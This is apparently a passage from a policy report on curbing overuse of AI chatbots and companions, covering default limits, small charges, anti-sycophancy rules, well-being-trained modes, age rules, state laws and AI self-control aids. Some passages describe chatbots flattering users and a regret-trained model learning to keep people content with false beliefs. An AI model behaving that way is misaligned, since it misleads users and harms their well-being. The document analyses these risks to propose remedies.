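| The user is too young to judge | Age rules and parental controls | Relying on the user's own choice |

An advantage of limits is that they can target the people who need them. In their policy brief on digital addiction, Allcott and colleagues suggest requiring platforms to include tools for setting limits and to prompt people regularly to consider using them. The prompts matter because most people in their experiment set limits only after being shown how.

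Their brief also suggests default limits that users can adjust or turn off. A default reaches naive users, who would never ask for a limit. It also interrupts people who have no problem, but they can remove it in a few seconds. Because it would be just as easy to remove at 1 a.m., changes could take effect the next day, as they did in the experiment. That delay would be reasonable for a companion app but could be dangerous for an assistant that someone needs in an emergency.

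### What a small charge can do

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, find that a small tax on a tempting product does more good than harm, even though people with perfect self-control also have to pay it.

The chatbot example shows why. The biased user opens the app for any evening worth more than 9, and a patient user only for one worth more than 15. An immediate charge of 1 would make the biased user give up evenings worth between 9 and 10, each of which would have left them 5 to 6 worse off. The patient user would give up evenings worth between 15 and 16, losing at most 1 on each.

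Larger charges are less favourable. The table assumes that evenings of every value are equally common and that the government returns the money to the public.

| Charge | Total gain to a biased user | Total loss to a patient user | Average effect if one user in five is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 | +0.7 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 4.5 | −0.9 |
| 6 | 18 | 18 | −10.8 |

A charge of 6 corrects the biased user perfectly, but it would do a lot of harm if four users in five had no bias. In this example, the best charge is 6 times the share of users who are biased, or 1.2 if one in five is.

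O'Donoghue and Rabin apply the same reasoning to potato chips with a later health cost of twice their price. If half of customers have a β of 0.9 and the rest have no bias, the best tax is about 15% of the price. If only a fifth are biased, it is about 6%. When the government returns the revenue equally to everyone, unbiased people can end up better off, because biased people buy more and so pay more of the tax.

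They also propose a "sin licence", which separates biased users from patient ones. Suppose opening the app costs 6, but anyone who buys a one-cent licence the day before can open it free. A day ahead, both kinds of user buy the licence only if they expect the evening to be worth more than 15. A patient user therefore pays a cent instead of 6, while the charge of 6 gives a biased user without a licence a good reason to stay away. A real licence might last a month or a year, so that people decide how much to use the app only occasionally instead of every night.

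The licence works only if people make good judgements in advance. Someone who underestimates the later cost as 5 will buy a licence for any evening worth more than 5, and will then harm themselves without paying the charge. Someone with projection bias may buy a year's licence on a lonely evening. An ordinary charge is safer when nobody knows why people overuse a product, because it discourages use whatever the reason.

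O'Donoghue and Rabin leave habit formation out of their model. They note that if the people most prone to overuse hardly respond to prices, the best policy could conceivably be a subsidy. Someone deeply attached to an AI companion might pay a charge on use without cutting back, and end up with less money.

### Why not charge for each message?

A tax suits sugary drinks much better than it suits chatbots. Allcott and co-authors estimate that the best nationwide US tax on sugary drinks is between 1 and 2.1 cents an ounce. Each ounce does about as much harm as any other, but the harm from a message to a general-purpose chatbot varies enormously, because the message may be a question about a tax return or the start of a third hour of conversation at 1 a.m.

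A charge per message would treat helpful and harmful uses the same. It would discourage uses that present-biased people may already neglect, such as practising maths with a demanding AI tutor, but would barely affect a student who copies a week's homework with a single request. Users could also pay less by sending fewer, longer messages while still staying up just as late.

Even a small charge per message could drive many people away. At 30 messages a day, one cent each comes to about $9 a month, and the median American user in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey valued a month of AI at only about $11.

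People could also switch to an untaxed product. Allcott and co-authors estimate that the best tax for a single city could be as much as 60% lower than the national one, because people would shop outside the city. A chatbot user can move to a foreign service or run a model on their own computer without travelling at all.

An hourly charge on companion apps late at night would fit the harm better. The money should go to someone other than the developer, who would otherwise earn more from the conversations the charge discourages. But the right charge depends on how many companion users are biased and by how much, and nobody has good estimates of either.

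### Correcting mistaken beliefs

Information can help people who are mistaken about a product without affecting those who already understand it, but it only works if people take it in. Allcott and Sunstein cite a survey in which 40% of Americans said they hadn't thought about fuel costs at all when they last bought a car, even though cars carry fuel-economy labels. Warnings about flattery have also done little to reduce its influence.

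Changing the chatbot is more promising. JCOTS suggests that Virginia could require developers to offer a default model with limited sycophancy, and let users who create an account choose other versions. Users who want comfort could still get it, but they would have to choose it. A common rule would also protect developers from losing users to more flattering rivals, at least among companies that obey it.

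Such a rule needs a measurable definition of sycophancy. Regulators could test how often a model sides with people whom others judged in the wrong, as Cheng and colleagues did. A model could pass that test and still give one-sided advice about investments, so regulators would need a range of tests. They should also check that developers haven't reduced flattery by making their models cold or needlessly critical.

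### Training on what happens later

Anderson and colleagues want developers to change what they train for, not just how the finished product behaves. They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest still likes them. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply each time, but weeks of that reassurance can keep the person from facing the truth, and rating replies one at a time will not detect this harm.

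One proposal is for developers to offer at least one mode that they train and evaluate for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a "concierge" that follows instructions, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. They could overrule its advice at any time.

The developer could train this mode in several ways, from cheapest to most expensive:

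- Score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user see another person's perspective.
- Train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and reward the chatbot accordingly.
- Follow up with users weeks later and favour the kinds of conversation that led to less regret or more clarity.

Regret is a risky target on its own because people with false beliefs may not feel any, as was the case for some of Claude's users. A model trained to minimise regret could therefore learn to keep people content with their false beliefs. Anderson and colleagues also mention progress towards goals and more accurate beliefs. Developers should give most weight to outcomes that don't depend on what the chatbot has led the user to think, such as an exam result.

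Making the mode optional partly answers the charge of paternalism, but it limits how many people the mode will help. Someone who believes their flattering chatbot is already impartial has little reason to switch. Follow-ups require personal information, so Anderson and colleagues want them to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible. Their paper is a proposal, with no trial results to show whether such a mode would work.

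### Children and recalls

The dispute over whose judgement counts matters less for young children, because few people think children's choices should always stand. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that policymakers could treat young children's decisions as unreliable and be guided instead by the choices of similar people with sounder judgement.

Bernstein (2026) argues in *From Bans to Recalls* that the parts of the brain that respond to social rewards develop before those that govern impulse control, which mature only in the mid-twenties. Teenagers also need practice with disagreement and embarrassment, which an endlessly agreeable companion doesn't provide. These points support special protection for teenagers, but they don't establish the age at which that protection should end. JCOTS adds that the evidence on minors' use of chatbots is limited and that adults have suffered documented harms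 too.

Age rules can also reduce everyone else's privacy, because companies may have to collect more personal data to identify which users are children. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require age checks for AI companions and ban minors from using them. JCOTS prefers restricting the riskiest features on minors' accounts by default and letting parents loosen the restrictions.

Bernstein would regulate companion chatbots more like medicines. Companies would have to prove that a product is safe before launching it, and authorities could recall it afterwards. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, but the threat of a compulsory one encourages companies to test carefully. Bernstein also argues that a company acting alone would lose users to more engaging competitors.

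Slow or rare harms would be difficult to catch through approval before launch. A harm that takes a year to emerge may not appear until the developer has replaced the model, and even a large trial could miss a rare crisis. Recalls suit rare crises better because they can be based on reports from real users, but some people will already have been harmed by then.

### What the law requires so far

New York passed the first American law specifically about chatbots in 2025, and California followed with SB 243. According to JCOTS, New York requires operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts or self-harm. California requires operators to have a protocol to prevent companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and forbids sexually explicit conduct with users known to be minors. It also requires operators to tell minors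 that the chatbot isn't human and remind them every three hours to take a break.

By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws. Congress had passed none, but the House had approved a bill that included break reminders for minors after three hours.

These laws focus on crises, which are the gravest harms but have little to do with present bias, and do much less about slower harms. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues' experiment, using a banner to tell adults that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect.

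Reminders every three hours also come very late. The average participant in the social media experiment spent less than three hours a day on all the apps combined, so they wouldn't have seen a reminder even if they had done all of it in one sitting. A teenager who opens a companion app at 10 p.m. wouldn't see one until 1 a.m.

JCOTS suggests reminders every two hours for users of all ages and a summary of use at the end of each session. It also suggests banning designs that make it hard to leave, and turning off follow-up questions by default. These last two measures seem more promising than the reminders because they make a conversation less gripping from the start.

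Enforcement may be weak. JCOTS warns that the exemptions in these laws could cover mainstream chatbots, that terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague, and that state attorneys general have few resources to spare. Companies might also challenge limits on chatbot design under the First Amendment, which protects the right to listen as well as the right to speak.

OpenAI introduced break reminders in 2025, but there seems to be no published trial of whether they shorten chatbot sessions or improve sleep. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people ignored routine pop-ups unrelated to what they were doing. The limits in the social media experiment did reduce use, but people had chosen them themselves.

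### Using AI to strengthen self-control

AI can also help people keep to their plans. In *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2026) had an AI interview 2,719 people in Britain and the United States, who spent an average of about three hours a day on social media. They randomly assigned each person to one of four conversations. In "change talk", the AI drew out the person's own reasons for cutting down. In "decisional balance", it explored the advantages and disadvantages evenly. In "direct persuasion", it argued for cutting down and gave advice. The control group discussed how they used their time.

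| Conversation | Change in ideal daily use | Reduction people predicted | Reduction reported about two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change talk | 7–8 minutes less | 25 minutes | 11–12 minutes |
| Decisional balance | Not reported as significant | 14.5 minutes | 11–12 minutes |
| Direct persuasion | 7–8 minutes less | 39 minutes | 24 minutes |

Direct persuasion worked best, perhaps because it put more emphasis on practical steps, such as installing an app blocker. Change talk did more to convince people that social media had downsides for them. Compared with the control group, it also raised the amount they would pay for a blocker by $0.82, from $3.00. People given either treatment cut down by much less than they had predicted, as naive users would.

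People's ideal use changed less than their reported use, so the conversations apparently helped them act on wishes they already had, as well as changing those wishes a little. The reductions were self-reported, although the reports correlated strongly with screenshots of actual use from those who supplied them. The effects of change talk and decisional balance on use were only weakly significant, and two weeks is too short to show whether the changes last.

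Choi and colleagues built an assistant that helps people stay on task while they use their computer. Users say what they intend to do and answer a couple of clarifying questions. The assistant then checks the screen every two seconds and sends a gentle reminder if they drift away. This avoids a common problem with app blockers. One person the researchers interviewed had to switch off a blocker to study English on YouTube, and then got distracted there.

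Over three weeks, 22 people tried the assistant, a simple reminder and a version that only recorded their activity. They were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the simple reminder. The trial was small, and an AI model judged what counted as off task. Some participants found the notifications a burden.

A similar assistant could work better than a time limit for general-purpose chatbots, because it could detect whether someone who had planned to revise for an exam was still revising or had started chatting. It would have to read private conversations, so users would need to trust whoever runs it. A chatbot's developer could build the feature most easily, but a developer that earned money from longer conversations would have less reason to make it effective.
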